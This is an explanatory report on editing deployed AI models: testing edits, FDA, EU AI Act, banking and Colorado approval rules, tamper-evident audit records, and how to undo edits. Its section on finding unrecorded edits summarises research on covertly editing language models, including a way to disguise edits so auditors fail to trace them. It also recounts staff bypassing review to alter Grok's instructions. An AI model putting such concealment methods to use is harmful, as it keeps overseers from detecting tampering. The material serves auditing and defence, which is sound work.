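| Have independent experts review the changed decisions without seeing scores or outcomes | They prefer the old decisions, or disagree too often to support the new ones |
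| Run past cases through every system that uses the score | Another system receives scores outside its tested range, or its errors or alarms exceed the agreed limit |
| Run the edited model silently on new patients | It changes clearly more or fewer decisions than the past cases suggested |

The second test would have caught the wrong points in PATTERN if the checker had taken the correct points from the developers' code rather than the published tables. For a language model, the third test should include questions unrelated to the edit, because an edit can change the answers to those too.

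A fall in overall accuracy is not on the list, since it is to be expected with an edit like the asthma one. The checker should still find out which cases changed.

Very small groups will usually fail the fourth test. With 28 patients, the interval reaches 12 percent even if the edit makes no errors. In that case, the hospital can replace the statistical limit with a review of all 28 records by two independent physicians. If the physicians cannot support the new decisions, the edit should not go ahead.

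## Finding out whether an edit needs approval

An edit that passes all its tests may still need a regulator's approval. Most of the relevant rules are written as if the company that built a model is also the one changing it. They are fairly clear for manufacturers, but unclear for a hospital that edits a model.

### Change plans for medical devices in the US

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates much medical software as a device. A manufacturer that changes an authorised device must sometimes apply to the FDA again. For devices authorised through 510(k), the most common route, a new application is required if the change could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, or if it is a major change to the intended use.

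A manufacturer can settle in advance whether an edit needs approval by writing a *predetermined change control plan*. The FDA reviews the plan as part of an application to market the device, and the manufacturer can then make the planned changes without applying again. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) recommends that a plan have three parts. The examples in the table are invented.

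| Part | What it covers | Example for a sepsis score |
|---|---|---|
| Description of modifications | The planned changes and how well the device must perform afterwards | Fill dips in the temperature curve above 100°F. Missed cases must not rise, and false alarms may rise by at most one percentage point |
| Modification protocol | How the manufacturer will develop, test and release each change | Two physicians agree on the new curve, and a statistician tests it on 5,000 children from outside the training data |
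| Impact assessment | The benefits and risks of the changes, and how the protocol limits the risks | Fewer late treatments but more unnecessary antibiotics, which the limit on false alarms keeps in check |

The description has to be specific. FDA Law Blog's *Small Change* (2025), which covers the December 2024 version of the guidance, reports that the FDA wants only a "limited number" of modifications, each specific enough to test. The manufacturer should also state when it will make the change, how many of the devices in use will get it and what users have to do. A plan that let physicians correct any curve that looked wrong would probably fail.

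Under the same version, manufacturers should state whether they will make a change automatically or manually, according to Healthcare Dive. They should also state whether the change will be the same on every device or vary by clinical site or patient. A site-specific change could have suited the head-injury model that worked much better in Oakland than at Mission Bay. The August 2025 guidance replaced this version but kept the three parts.

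So it seems a plan could cover a curve that a physician reshapes by hand, if the manufacturer explained beforehand how the physician would reshape it and how the manufacturer would test the result. The manufacturer should tell users in the labelling that the device has such a plan and that its performance may change.

Only the manufacturer can hold a plan, because the plan is part of its application. A hospital that buys the software does not gain the right to make the planned changes itself. If the manufacturer wants to make a change outside the plan, the ordinary test applies, and IntuitionLabs' *FDA Predetermined Change Control Plan PCCP Guide* notes that such a change does not automatically require a new application.

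### Where this leaves a hospital

A hospital that edits a sepsis score it bought from a vendor may become a *remanufacturer*, which FDA regulations define as anyone who does something to a finished device that significantly changes its performance, safety specifications or intended use. Remanufacturers have many of the same duties as manufacturers. An edit that changes no treatment decisions would probably not count, but one that puts dozens more children on antibiotics each year might, even if all of them needed the drugs.

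The hospital can avoid this risk by asking the vendor to make the edit, ideally as a site-specific change under a plan. This takes longer, and the vendor may refuse.

Two provisions might exempt a hospital that built its own score from some FDA requirements. A 2016 statute excludes some software from the definition of a device if it supports a professional's decision and lets the professional independently review the basis for its recommendation. The hospital has a stronger case for this exclusion if it uses an additive model with visible curves rather than a neural network, although a doctor treating a very sick child has little time for such a review. FDA regulations also exempt licensed practitioners from registering as manufacturers if they make or alter devices solely for use in their own practice. Neither provision clearly covers a score that one physician edits and 300 others use.

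### The EU's test for a substantial modification

The EU's AI Act sets requirements for *high-risk* systems, which include many medical devices and most systems for recruitment and credit scoring. The requirements cover risk management, data, documentation, transparency, human oversight, accuracy and robustness. Before selling such a system or putting it to use, the developer needs a *conformity assessment*, a check that the system meets these requirements. An outside body takes part in assessing most medical software, while developers of recruitment and credit-scoring systems assess their own.

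Under Article 3(23), a later change is a *substantial modification* if two things are true:

- The initial conformity assessment did not foresee or plan the change.
- The change affects the system's compliance with the high-risk requirements, or alters the purpose for which the developer had it assessed.

The law then treats the result as a new system, which needs a new conformity assessment. This may take less work than a first assessment, because the EU's general guide to product rules, which CERRE cites, lets manufacturers skip tests on anything the modification did not affect.

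The word "affects" causes difficulty because an edit that makes a model safer also affects its compliance. The general guide's test is instead whether a change has created a different hazard or increased the risk. A well-tested correction of the asthma pattern would probably not count as substantial by that standard, but it could under a literal reading of the Act.

The asthma edit could also change the pneumonia model's purpose, even though it alters only one number. It may do so if the developer had the model assessed for predicting deaths under usual care and a hospital edits it to predict deaths without admission. If the documents already name admission decisions as the purpose, the edit only improves the model for that purpose.

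Article 43(4) makes an exception for systems that continue to learn while in use: changes are not substantial modifications if the developer determined them in advance and described them in the technical documentation. A physician's edit is not something the system learns, so this exception may not apply to it. The developer can instead rely on Article 3(23), which excludes foreseen and planned changes. In both cases, the result has to stay within the limits that the developer assessed.

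Under Article 25, a deployer that makes a substantial modification to a high-risk system becomes its provider, the Act's term for a developer, and takes on the developer's duties. The same happens if the deployer puts its own name on a high-risk system, or gives a system that wasn't high-risk a new purpose that makes it so. This can also affect compensation claims under the Product Liability Directive.

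The original developer must then give the new developer the information and technical access it needs, unless the original developer had clearly ruled out turning its system into a high-risk one. But CERRE notes that the Act does not seem to require whoever modified the system to tell the original developer. A vendor might therefore go on answering questions about a model without knowing that its customer has edited it.

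### Five changes to a recruitment system

CERRE tests these rules on an invented retailer that buys a system for ranking applicants for entry-level shop jobs. The retailer's personnel department then starts using the system to choose employees for promotion, feeding in performance reviews and attendance data and adding a feature that analyses candidates' videos. CERRE says this is probably a substantial modification. It also describes four smaller changes without deciding whether they count, so the last four answers in the table are inferences from the wording of the Act.

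| Change | Would the vendor have foreseen it? | Is it substantial? |
|---|---|---|
| Use for promotions, with new data and video analysis | No | Very likely |
| Use for all advertised jobs | Not if the assessment covered only entry-level shop jobs | Probably, because the purpose is wider |
| Regular retraining on the last 12 months of applications | Only if it planned for this | Not if planned and within limits. Otherwise it depends on how accuracy changes for different groups |
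| New scoring weights and a lower shortlist cut-off, set through the vendor's interface | Yes, within some range | Probably not within that range |
| The vendor swaps in a newer language model | Only if it planned for this | Probably, if accuracy changes a lot, but the vendor remains the provider |

The change to the scoring weights is closest to a physician's edit. The vendor built an interface for changing the weights, which shows that it expected customers to do so. But a slider that runs from 0 to 100 percent does not prove that anyone assessed every setting.

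Suppose a slider sets how much weight the system gives to an unbroken employment history, and the vendor assessed settings from 0 to 20 percent. The retailer moves the slider to 60 percent. People who took years off to raise children, most of them women, drop down the ranking. The vendor did not foresee this setting, and it changes how the system treats women, so the retailer has probably become the provider of a high-risk system. At 15 percent, the retailer would have remained a deployer. A vendor that offers such a slider should state the assessed range or, better, cap the slider at 20 percent.

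Article 3(23) of the Act covers any change to an AI system, including the lower cut-off, which is not an edit because it leaves the weights alone. The retailer therefore needs to ask the same questions about both settings.

CERRE observes that vendors can choose how much their first assessment covers. A broad assessment requires more testing and is more expensive for the vendor, but it lets customers adjust the system freely, without having to assess their own changes as they would under a narrow one. A hospital that expects its physicians to propose edits should therefore ask what the vendor's assessment covers before buying the system.

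Many small edits can add up to a large one. CERRE suggests that regulators could require a periodic check on whether a series of minor updates amounts to a substantial modification, but warns that this would create more work. Such a check makes sense for edits. The physician who revised the sepsis model reshaped several curves in one session, and judging each curve separately would miss their combined effect on a child with a fever, fast breathing and low blood pressure.

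A trial may also fall under the Act's conditions for testing high-risk systems in real-world settings, which include a written plan, registration and the informed consent of the people involved. A hospital that runs an edited model beside the old one may be doing this kind of testing, even if staff never see the new scores. CERRE asks for guidance on where such testing begins.

### Dates and missing guidelines

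The high-risk rules do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July 2026, postponed them. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates:

- **2 December 2027** for stand-alone systems in the fields listed in Annex III, such as employment and access to essential services, which include credit.
- **2 August 2028** for systems that are part of products under EU safety law, such as medical devices.

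Systems on the market before the relevant date stay exempt from the high-risk rules until someone significantly changes their design. The Act's introductory notes equate such a change with a substantial modification. An unplanned edit to an old model could therefore bring the whole system under the Act. Systems meant for public authorities must eventually comply even if nobody changes them.

As of late November 2026, the European Commission does not appear to have published its promised guidelines on substantial modification. Its *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026), from May, cover only which systems are high-risk and leave developers' and deployers' obligations to later documents. In June, CERRE still expected guidelines on modification. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, reports on a new draft template for assessing a system's effects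 on fundamental rights but mentions no guidelines on modification.

Technical standards that would make it easier to tell whether an edit affects compliance are also late. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), in an update from October 2026, counts one published standard for high-risk systems, on quality management. Until more guidance arrives, a hospital or bank will have to write down its own reasons for treating an edit as minor, and a regulator may later disagree.

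### Small edits to general-purpose models

Under the AI Act, a hospital that edits a large language model may also count as the provider (developer) of a *general-purpose model*, one that can do many different tasks. Providers of these models have separate duties, such as documenting how they trained the model. According to Commission guidelines of July 2025, someone who modifies such a model becomes the provider of the modified version if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The guidelines presume such a change if the modification used more than a third of the computing power used to train the original.

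Edits fall far below this threshold. A common estimate of the number of arithmetic operations needed for training is

6 × (number of weights) × (number of tokens processed)

where a token is a word or part of one. An invented model with 8 billion weights and 15 trillion tokens of training text takes about 7.2 × 10²³ operations, so the threshold is 2.4 × 10²³. If an editor runs 10 million tokens through the model while working out and testing an edit, she uses at most about 4.8 × 10¹⁷ operations. She could do this 500,000 times before reaching the threshold.

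Computing power is a poor measure of what an edit does. GPT-6 Astra's repair of a small language model, for example, changed very few weights but raised the small model's mathematics score about sixfold. Computing power is a more reasonable measure for further training, since a model that processes more text usually learns more.

The presumption is only an indication, so the Commission could still decide that a small edit made a significant difference. It would have little reason to do so for most hospital edits, because correcting which drug a model recommends does not make the model more general or more capable, though it may matter a great deal to patients.

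The high-risk rules matter more for these patients, and they have no computing threshold. CERRE gives the example of a company that uses a general-purpose chat system to build a tool for ranking job applicants. The new purpose makes the company the provider of a high-risk system, even if it changes no weights. A hospital that turned a chat system into a tool for emergency triage would also become the provider of a high-risk system. It would have to assess the tool from scratch, because a general-purpose system has no earlier conformity assessment to compare an edit with.

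### Banking

Under SR 11-7, a supervisory letter from 2011, regulators expected American banks to validate material changes to their models. The regulators withdrew the letter on 17 April 2026. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, announced the replacement in its bulletin *Model Risk Management* (2026), and the Federal Reserve issued the same guidance as *SR 26-2* (2026).

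The new guidance still covers testing, validation, monitoring, internal controls and models from outside vendors. But it sets no enforceable standards, and the bulletin states that banks will not face supervisory criticism for not following it. The regulators expect it to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. They also withdrew a 1997 bulletin on examining credit-scoring models (Orrick, *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks*, 2026).

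The guidance defines a model as a complex method that applies statistical, economic or financial theory to data, and an additive loan model fits that definition. The guidance excludes generative AI because the regulators consider it new and fast-changing. It therefore offers banks official advice on testing an edit to a loan model's curve, but not an edit to a language model, where side effects are much harder to predict. The regulators plan to ask banks and others for information about such models.

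The Bank of England expects more of banks that have permission to use their own models to calculate how much capital they need. Its Prudential Regulation Authority set out principles for managing models at these banks in SS1/23, a 2023 statement that took effect in May 2024. One principle covers *post-model adjustments*, changes to a model's output that make up for something the model misses. For example, a bank might add 10 percent to its predicted loan losses because the model has never seen a sharp rise in interest rates. The bank should have a single documented process for reviewing and approving such adjustments. If an adjustment compensates for a flaw in the model, the bank should also plan to fix the flaw.

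An edit changes the model itself, so it falls under the principles on developing and independently validating models. A credit officer could often get the same result by raising a curve in the model or by adding points to the finished score. The bank should make sure neither route is noticeably easier, or people will choose a route because it is easier.

### Colorado's changing definition

Colorado replaced its definition of a major modification before the original took effect. The original, in the Colorado General Assembly's *Colorado 2024 SB205 Second Reading Amendment L 003* (2024), defined an "intentional and substantial modification" as a deliberate change that created a new, reasonably foreseeable risk of algorithmic discrimination. Many edits to a loan model could have met that test. For instance, raising the score of people with no debt might favour one age group over another.

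Under the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), which the governor signed on 14 May 2026, the test is instead whether a deliberate change materially alters the system's "intended, documented, advertised, configured, or contracted use". An edit that changes who gets a loan but not what the model is used for would not normally meet that test.

A second category in the act, the "material update", fits edits better. It includes a change to model parameters (weights) if the developer knows or should know that the change is likely to materially affect the system's outputs or performance. The developer must tell deployers about such an update within a reasonable time.

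Neither category requires anyone's approval. A bank that edits a model it built only for its own use is not a developer under the act, so it has no deployers to notify, but it must still explain its refusals to applicants. The act largely exempts health providers covered by federal privacy law and medical devices under FDA oversight. It is due to take effect on 1 January 2027, but according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026), a court challenge by the AI company xAI could delay it.

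### The sepsis edits under medical rules

Whether an edit needs approval depends heavily on the details, as two of the physician's edits to the sepsis model show. One fills the dip in the temperature curve, and the other raises the scores for very low blood pressure. Suppose the model is in use and a regulator considers it a medical device.

| Who makes the edits | US | EU |
|---|---|---|
| The manufacturer, as planned | No new application | No new conformity assessment under the AI Act |
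| The manufacturer, without a plan | New application if the edits could significantly affect safety or effectiveness | New assessment if the edits affect compliance |
| A hospital, in a vendor's model | May count as a remanufacturer | May take on the manufacturer's duties under device law, and the provider's under the AI Act |
| A hospital, in its own model | Depends on the two exemptions | Depends on an exemption for devices that hospitals make for themselves |

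The temperature edit is easier to plan for. A manufacturer can describe it in advance as filling unexplained dips, with a limit on false alarms. The blood pressure edit deliberately accepts more false alarms, so the manufacturer would have to justify that choice to the FDA and would struggle to argue that the edit doesn't affect safety. If the same release contains both edits, the manufacturer should assess them together.

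EU medical device law already places the manufacturer's obligations on anyone who changes a device on the market in a way that may affect its compliance. A hospital that edits a vendor's score therefore can't wait until August 2028 to ask whether the edit needs approval.

EU device law exempts a hospital that built the score itself from most requirements if the hospital does not pass the device on to another organisation, has suitable quality management and can show that no equivalent product on the market meets its patients' needs. The AI Act's high-risk rules for medical devices may also not apply, because they cover only devices that need an outside assessment. But Annex III of the Act separately lists emergency triage as a high-risk use. The sepsis model uses the note on why a child came in, so its score may be available at triage. If staff use it to decide who sees a doctor first, the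 high-risk rules would apply from December 2027.

### The loan edit under banking rules

The loan edit raises the score of applicants who have almost no debt. An American bank doesn't need a regulator's permission to make it. Under the 2026 guidance, a large bank would sensibly treat the edit as a change to the model, have someone independent validate it and get approval through its internal process. A British bank covered by SS1/23 should do the same, and its supervisor can ask for evidence that it did.

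The European Commission's *AI Act* page gives credit scoring as an example of a high-risk use. From December 2027, a bank that built its own model would have to decide whether the edit is a substantial modification and, if so, carry out a new conformity assessment itself. Whether or not the modification is substantial, the bank may also have to update its assessment of the system's effects on fundamental rights, as certain deployers must when relevant facts change.

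American lenders must also follow binding credit regulations, which the change in supervisory guidance did not affect. Under these regulations, a scoring system counts as "empirically derived" only if the lender develops, validates and regularly revalidates it with accepted statistical methods. Otherwise it counts as judgmental, and the lender has less freedom to use an applicant's age. A bank that makes the loan edit for fairness, as one of Wang and colleagues' participants did, should check that the model still predicts repayment well enough to count as empirically derived.

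## Recording who changed what, and why

Years after an edit, an inspector, a patient's family or a new colleague may ask about it. To answer, a hospital needs an *audit trail*, a record that lets an outsider find out who changed what, when, why and with whose approval. GAM Changer keeps part of this record automatically.

### What GAM Changer records

The tool's history panel works like Git, a program that software developers use to track changes to code. Whenever the user commits an edit, the tool stores a snapshot of the whole model with the time, a unique identifier and a message. The tool drafts the message, which describes the change, and the user can add her reasons. She can return to any earlier snapshot. Once she has confirmed her edits, the tool saves this history along with the model.

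P3, the data scientist who worried about unjustified edits, especially liked this panel. P3's company has its models audited, and the history would help with writing the documentation.

However, the published description leaves out several things an auditor would need. Wang and colleagues mention no check of the user's identity. P6 followed a company custom of adding a name to each message, but anyone can type any name. One name may also not be enough, since a log of who clicked in the pneumonia session would omit the physician.

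The description also doesn't include approval by a second person or storage that the editor cannot alter. The tool runs on her computer, where she can rewrite messages and discard edits. This is convenient while she experiments, but it would also let her hide a failed attempt.

Finally, nothing links a version of the model to the patients it scored. If an edit turns out to be harmful, the hospital has to find every patient scored while that edit was in use. The simplest solution is to store the version's identifier with every score.

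### A record for one sepsis edit

The table shows what an adequate record would contain, using the edit to very low blood pressure in the sepsis model as an example. The middle column comes from Wang and colleagues' account, and the entries in the right column are invented.

| Field | Published account | What the hospital would add |
|---|---|---|
| Old values | The score peaks at a reading of −15 and falls below it | The score of every bin, such as 0.21 at −22 |
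| New values | 0.38 for all bins below −15 | The identifier of the new version |
| Reason | Very low blood pressure is a sign of sepsis, and missed cases are worse than false alarms | The score decides which children a doctor sees first |
| Evidence | Clinical knowledge; 19 of 5,000 children had readings below −20, most likely errors | Two physicians reviewed the notes of 40 such children |
| Test results | None for this edit | In 5,000 other children, one fewer missed case and nine more false alarms |
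| Dissent | None | One nurse would prefer to repeat the measurement |
| Approver | None; the physician decided after discussion with three researchers | Names of the committee members, with the date |
| Time in use | None; a large hospital was due to adapt the model | From 9:00 on 1 March 2027 |
| Conditions for withdrawal | None | More than five extra false alarms in a month |

The record has to give the old and new values as numbers, because nobody can reverse an edit described only as "raised the scores for low blood pressure". The hospital should set the conditions for withdrawing an edit before it goes live, when nobody has a result to defend yet.

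Dissent is the easiest field to leave blank. If false alarms do rise, the next committee can see from the nurse's comment that there was an alternative. Rejected alternatives belong in the record for the same reason. Wang and colleagues give a good example when they explain why the physician chose the monotone tool over a straight slope for breathing rate.

For a neural network, a list of old and new weights would let the hospital undo the edit, but a physician would learn nothing from those numbers. The record also needs the written statement of what the edit should achieve and a list of the test decisions it changed. It should also specify the software and number format, since some of the repaired radiotherapy networks failed only in 16-bit arithmetic.

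### How hashes and signatures reveal tampering

A *hash* is a short code that a computer calculates from a file. The same file always gives the same hash, and almost any change gives a different one. In a *hash chain*, the computer calculates each entry's hash from the entry's content and the previous entry's hash.

A toy version multiplies the previous hash by 7, adds 13 times the new score in hundredths, and keeps the last two digits. The first entry has no previous hash and a new score of 0.38, so 13 × 38 = 494 and its hash is 94. The second entry has a new score of 0.52, so 7 × 94 + 13 × 52 = 1,334 and its hash is 34.

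| Entry (scores partly invented) | New score | Hash | Hash if someone changes the first score to 0.28 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Very low blood pressure | 0.38 | 94 | 64 |
| 2. Dip in the temperature curve | 0.52 | 34 | 24 |
| 3. Very slow breathing | 0.45 | 23 | 53 |

Suppose false alarms pile up, and the editor changes 0.38 to 0.28 in the record to make her edit look smaller. The first entry no longer matches its hash of 94. She can recalculate all three hashes, but then the last one becomes 53. If a partner hospital has written down the original last hash, 23, it can still prove that someone altered the record. The editor's hospital should send the newest hash to an outsider after every entry. This also makes it possible to detect deletion of the last entry, which would otherwise leave a shorter chain with no visible fault.

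The toy formula is easy to cheat because a score of 1.38 also gives 94. SHA-256, a widely used hash function, has about 10⁷⁷ possible values, and nobody has published a way to find two different files with the same value.

A *digital signature* links an entry to a person. The approver signs the entry's hash with a secret key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. If the editor rewrites the entry, the old signature no longer matches, and she cannot produce a new one without the approver's key. The signature proves only that someone used that key, so it is weak evidence of who approved the entry if the key is stored on a shared ward computer.

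An ordinary hash shows that a file has changed but not where. *Lightweight CNN Model Hashing with Higher-Order Statistics and Chaotic Mapping* (2025) proposes a hash for image-recognition networks that is also meant to locate the change. A hospital that has kept the old snapshot can instead compare it with the current file weight by weight.

None of this shows that the stated reason was the real one. A credit officer whose bonus depends on the number of loans can write that an edit is fairer to people with no debt, and the chain will preserve that explanation whether or not it is true.

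A chain also cannot show whether people recorded every edit. The hospital can detect some unrecorded edits by hashing the model in use every night and comparing the result with the hash of the last approved version. But this detects only changes to the model file. In the federal prisons, the wrong points were in tables that staff filled in by hand, so the hash of the developers' model would have matched all year.

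### An unauthorised change to Grok

In May 2025 someone at xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, bypassed its review process and changed the chatbot Grok's *system prompt*, the written instructions that accompany every request. The change did not alter Grok's weights, but an edit to a model's weights could bypass review in the same way.

xAI's chatbot Grok began answering unrelated questions on the social network X with remarks about a "white genocide" in South Africa, a claim with little evidence. According to the company's statement, reprinted in VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout*, someone had changed the prompt at about 3:15 a.m. on 14 May to make Grok give a specific response on a political topic. xAI wrote that its existing review process "was circumvented in this incident", but did not explain how or name anyone.

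According to Bloomberg Law's *Musk's xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for 'White Genocide' Glitches* (2025), the company reversed the change and said it would publish Grok's prompts on the code-sharing site GitHub, add checks so that employees could not change the prompt without review, and have a team monitor Grok's answers around the clock. Of the eight developers in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025), only xAI and Anthropic published their prompts.

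Less than two months later, Grok was posting antisemitic messages. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) reports that an update to other code on 7 July restored outdated instructions and was live for 16 hours. xAI had to run experiments to find the lines responsible. One of them told Grok not to be afraid of offending "people who are politically correct". Willison pointed out in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt* that this line did not appear in the published history, which xAI updated by hand.

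Willison recommended publishing each prompt automatically when it goes live. A hospital should do the same with its model record. People who fill in a log by hand can record only the changes they know about and remember, and in July the people at xAI apparently did not know that the old instructions were back. The software that produces the scores should write each entry, based on what it has loaded.

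It is unclear how much xAI had changed by then. In the *Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism* (2025), which Senator Hickenlooper's office published, members of Congress asked which of the promised checks the company had put in place. Those checks might have missed the July update anyway if they covered only changes to the prompt itself.

### Finding edits that nobody recorded

A hospital that downloads a language model may get one that someone else has already edited. Youssef and colleagues, who warned about malicious editing, note that the websites where people share models do not verify uploaders' claims about what they changed. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) lists how a model has been modified since its release among the key questions in tracing where it came from.

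An auditor who has both the original and edited versions of an additive model can subtract one set of scores from the other to find every changed bin. Some edits leave traces even without the original for comparison. Levelling part of a curve produces a run of identical scores, and interpolating produces a perfectly regular slope. But automatic smoothing can leave similar traces.

Edits to language models are also much easier to trace if the auditor has the original weights. In the small ROME example earlier, the edit added a matrix with the rows (0, 0) and (2, 1). The second row is exactly the key for condition X. An auditor who subtracts the old matrix from the new one can therefore look for the condition whose key points in that direction. (In a real model she first has to multiply the difference by C, the summary of common keys.)

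*Reverse-Engineering Model Editing on Language Models* (Sun, Luo and colleagues, 2026) extended this idea to batches of 10 to 100 edits. The number of independent rows in the difference shows how many facts were edited. The method then identified, on average, 93 to 100 percent of the subjects of those facts. To find which question about a subject had been edited, it looked for the wording that made the new model much more certain of its answer than the old one. The right wording was among the top 20 guesses 94 to 99 percent of the time on one set of facts, but 55 to 90 percent of the time on another.

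The auditor has to know the editing method and have a list of possible subjects that includes the edited one. A hospital could list drugs and conditions, but might not think of everything an attacker would change. Sun and colleagues also show how to disguise an edit by mixing in the keys of unrelated subjects. With 100 edits, a perfect search would give the edited subjects an average rank of 50.5. Their search gave them an average rank of 50.8 before the disguise and 394 after it, while the edits worked as well as before.

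*Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (Youssef, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) examines what an auditor can learn from the edited weights alone. The researchers made 600 practice edits. They put each edited matrix into the model, gave it the same five meaningless tokens every time, and trained one layer to produce the answer the edit had inserted. They then tested it on new edits.

| Editing method | New answers identified |
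|---|---|
| ROME, four models | 91 to 99% |
| An improved version of ROME, four models | 89 to 99.7% |
| MEND, two models | Over 99% |
| MEMIT, Qwen2.5 and Mistral | 91% and 66% |
| AlphaEdit, two models | 2 to 3% |

These results are impressive for the older methods, but they rest on the generous assumptions that the auditor knows which matrices someone edited and with which method, and that each edit changes a single fact. The technique also recovers only the new answer, so an auditor who learns that someone inserted "drug B" still has to find out for which condition. It barely works on AlphaEdit, probably because AlphaEdit leaves the new answer less dominant in the weights. Sun and colleagues could trace the subjects of AlphaEdit edits, which is a strong argument for keeping the original weights.

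It is harder to tell whether anyone has edited a model at all. *Has this Fact been Edited?* (2024) presents a way to check particular facts but leaves this question open. *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* suggests a test that removes the strongest patterns from a matrix step by step and counts how many different continuations the model gives to ordinary text. Llama 3 gave an average of 1.84 different continuations with edited weights and 1.36 with the original weights. Because this gap is so small, I expect the test to misjudge many individual models.

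Holmov, Youssef and colleagues (2026), in *One Mask to Rule Them All*, may have found a better starting point. They report that ROME and MEMIT edits depend on the same subset of weights, whichever fact is edited. An auditor who cannot see the weights has fewer options, but Baser, Yeo and colleagues (2026), in *The Truth Beneath the Tokens*, recovered 80 percent of the original answers by changing only the input to the edited model.

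All of these studies used known editing methods to change facts in language models. None tested weights chosen by an AI system, like those GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 chose in November. For now, keeping a complete record of changes and a copy of the original weights is much more reliable than trying to detect edits.

### What the law requires

The EU's record-keeping rules for high-risk AI cover both edits and outputs, but in separate documents. The AI Act requires a provider to keep up-to-date technical documentation, including a description of relevant changes to the system over its lifetime and test reports dated and signed by the people responsible. The system must also log events automatically while in use. For most systems, the Act does not list what each log entry must contain, so it does not explicitly require entries to record the version of the weights.

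In the US, the FDA's quality rules for medical devices have incorporated the international standard ISO 13485 since February 2026. A manufacturer must review, verify and approve a design change before implementing it, validate it where appropriate, and keep records of these steps. The FDA's separate rules on electronic records require computer-generated, time-stamped audit trails in which changes do not obscure earlier entries, although the FDA announced in 2003 that it would generally not enforce this requirement. Electronic signatures must show the signer's name, the time and what the signature means, such as approval. These rules address much of what is missing from GAM Changer's description.

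| Rule | Does it cover edits? | Does it cover outputs? | How long to keep the record |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, technical documentation | Yes, relevant changes by the provider | No | 10 years after the system goes on the market or into service |
| EU AI Act, automatic logs | Only indirectly | Yes | At least six months |
| US device quality rules | Yes, design changes by the manufacturer | Only through complaints and similar reports | The device's lifetime, and at least two years after release |

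The EU's duties will start to apply with the other high-risk rules. A hospital that only uses a system must keep the logs it controls, but the provider must document changes. If the hospital makes an edit too small to count as a substantial modification, the AI Act may not require anyone to record it. The American rules have a similar gap because they bind a hospital only if it counts as a manufacturer.

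Six months is also short. If a family complains after a year, the hospital may still have a full description of the edit but no way to tell which version produced their child's score. The hospital should store the version's identifier in the patient's record, which is usually kept much longer. This also avoids creating a second store of sensitive data.

### Whether records discourage useful edits

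A physician may hesitate to sign a statement that she accepts more false alarms, knowing that someone may read it out after a child is harmed. If she does nothing, the dangerous pattern stays in the model and no document has her name on it. Recording only edits therefore gives physicians a reason not to make them. The hospital can reduce this bias by also recording the patterns that people report and, when a pattern is left alone, who decided that and why.

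People can also use records to find someone to blame. In February 2025, Grok had instructions to ignore sources saying that Musk and Donald Trump spread misinformation. Nolan (2025), in *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*, quotes the engineer, Igor Babuschkin, as writing that an employee had made the change "without asking anyone at the company for confirmation". That may well be true, but it also means that one person could change the instructions alone. Blaming the employee did not fix this, and in May someone bypassed review again.

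I know of no study that measures whether detailed records lead to fewer or better edits. P3's reaction suggests that some editors welcome such records, because a record made at the time can show that an edit was reasonable given what people knew. Vague records would not protect editors much, because colleagues would rely on memory and rumour to decide who was responsible.

The paperwork is easier to reduce. The physician made about seven edits in the sepsis session, and filling in nine fields for each would take longer than the editing. One record could cover the whole release, with only the values, reasons and evidence entered separately for each edit. The hospital could also show most staff only the roles of the people involved and keep the names for auditors and formal investigations. It should not drop the dissent field to spare people's feelings, but the nurse who would rather repeat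 the measurement could ask to appear there only as "a member of the nursing staff".

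## Monitoring an edited model and undoing an edit

Wang and colleagues built their tool so that users can undo any edit, but undoing restores only the weights. People can also call an edit reversible if the whole hospital can go back to working as it did before, or if someone can repair what happened to patients in the meantime. Restoring the weights takes seconds if there is a copy, but repairing the effects on patients can take much longer. In 2023, the American transplant system began repairing the effects of one weight in a kidney formula, and it has reached only some of the people that weight had harmed.

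### Restoring an additive model

Some edits erase the scores they replace. If three bins for very low blood pressure have scores of 0.21, 0.30 and 0.35, and an editor aligns them all at 0.38, the new curve doesn't show the old scores. Deleting an effect also erases them, because it sets every bin to zero. An editor who knows that a colleague raised some bins by 0.1 can lower them again, but the hospital needs the old snapshot to undo most other edits.

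Removing one edit while keeping a later one is harder. In the sepsis model, the physician flattened a dip between 103 and 104°F and then smoothed the curve between 104 and 105.5°F so that it only rose. Suppose the smoothing had started at 103°F and overlapped the first edit. The scores below are invented, and each bin contains the same number of children.

| Temperature (°F) | Original | Flattened | Flattened, then smoothed | Old score put back | Flattening subtracted | Original smoothed |
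|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 103 to 104 | 0.48 | 0.60 | 0.56 | 0.48 | 0.44 | 0.48 |
| 104 to 104.5 | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.54 |
| 104.5 to 105 | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.54 |
| 105 to 105.5 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 |

The last three columns show different ways to remove the flattening but keep the smoothing. Subtracting the 0.12 that the flattening added gives a child at 103.5°F a lower score than the original model did, which nobody intended. The other two methods give different scores to children between 104 and 105°F. Nobody has tested any of these three models.

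The hospital should normally go back to the last version released before the flattening, even though this also removes the smoothing. If it wants to keep the smoothing, it should treat the result as a new edit and test it. It should not restore just any snapshot from the history, because GAM Changer stores one after every edit and many are intermediate steps that never went into use.

### Restoring a neural network

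An editor who has stored the change to a network's weights can undo the edit by subtracting that change. In the small ROME example earlier, the edit for condition X added a matrix with the rows (0, 0) and (2, 1), and subtracting it restores the original weights.

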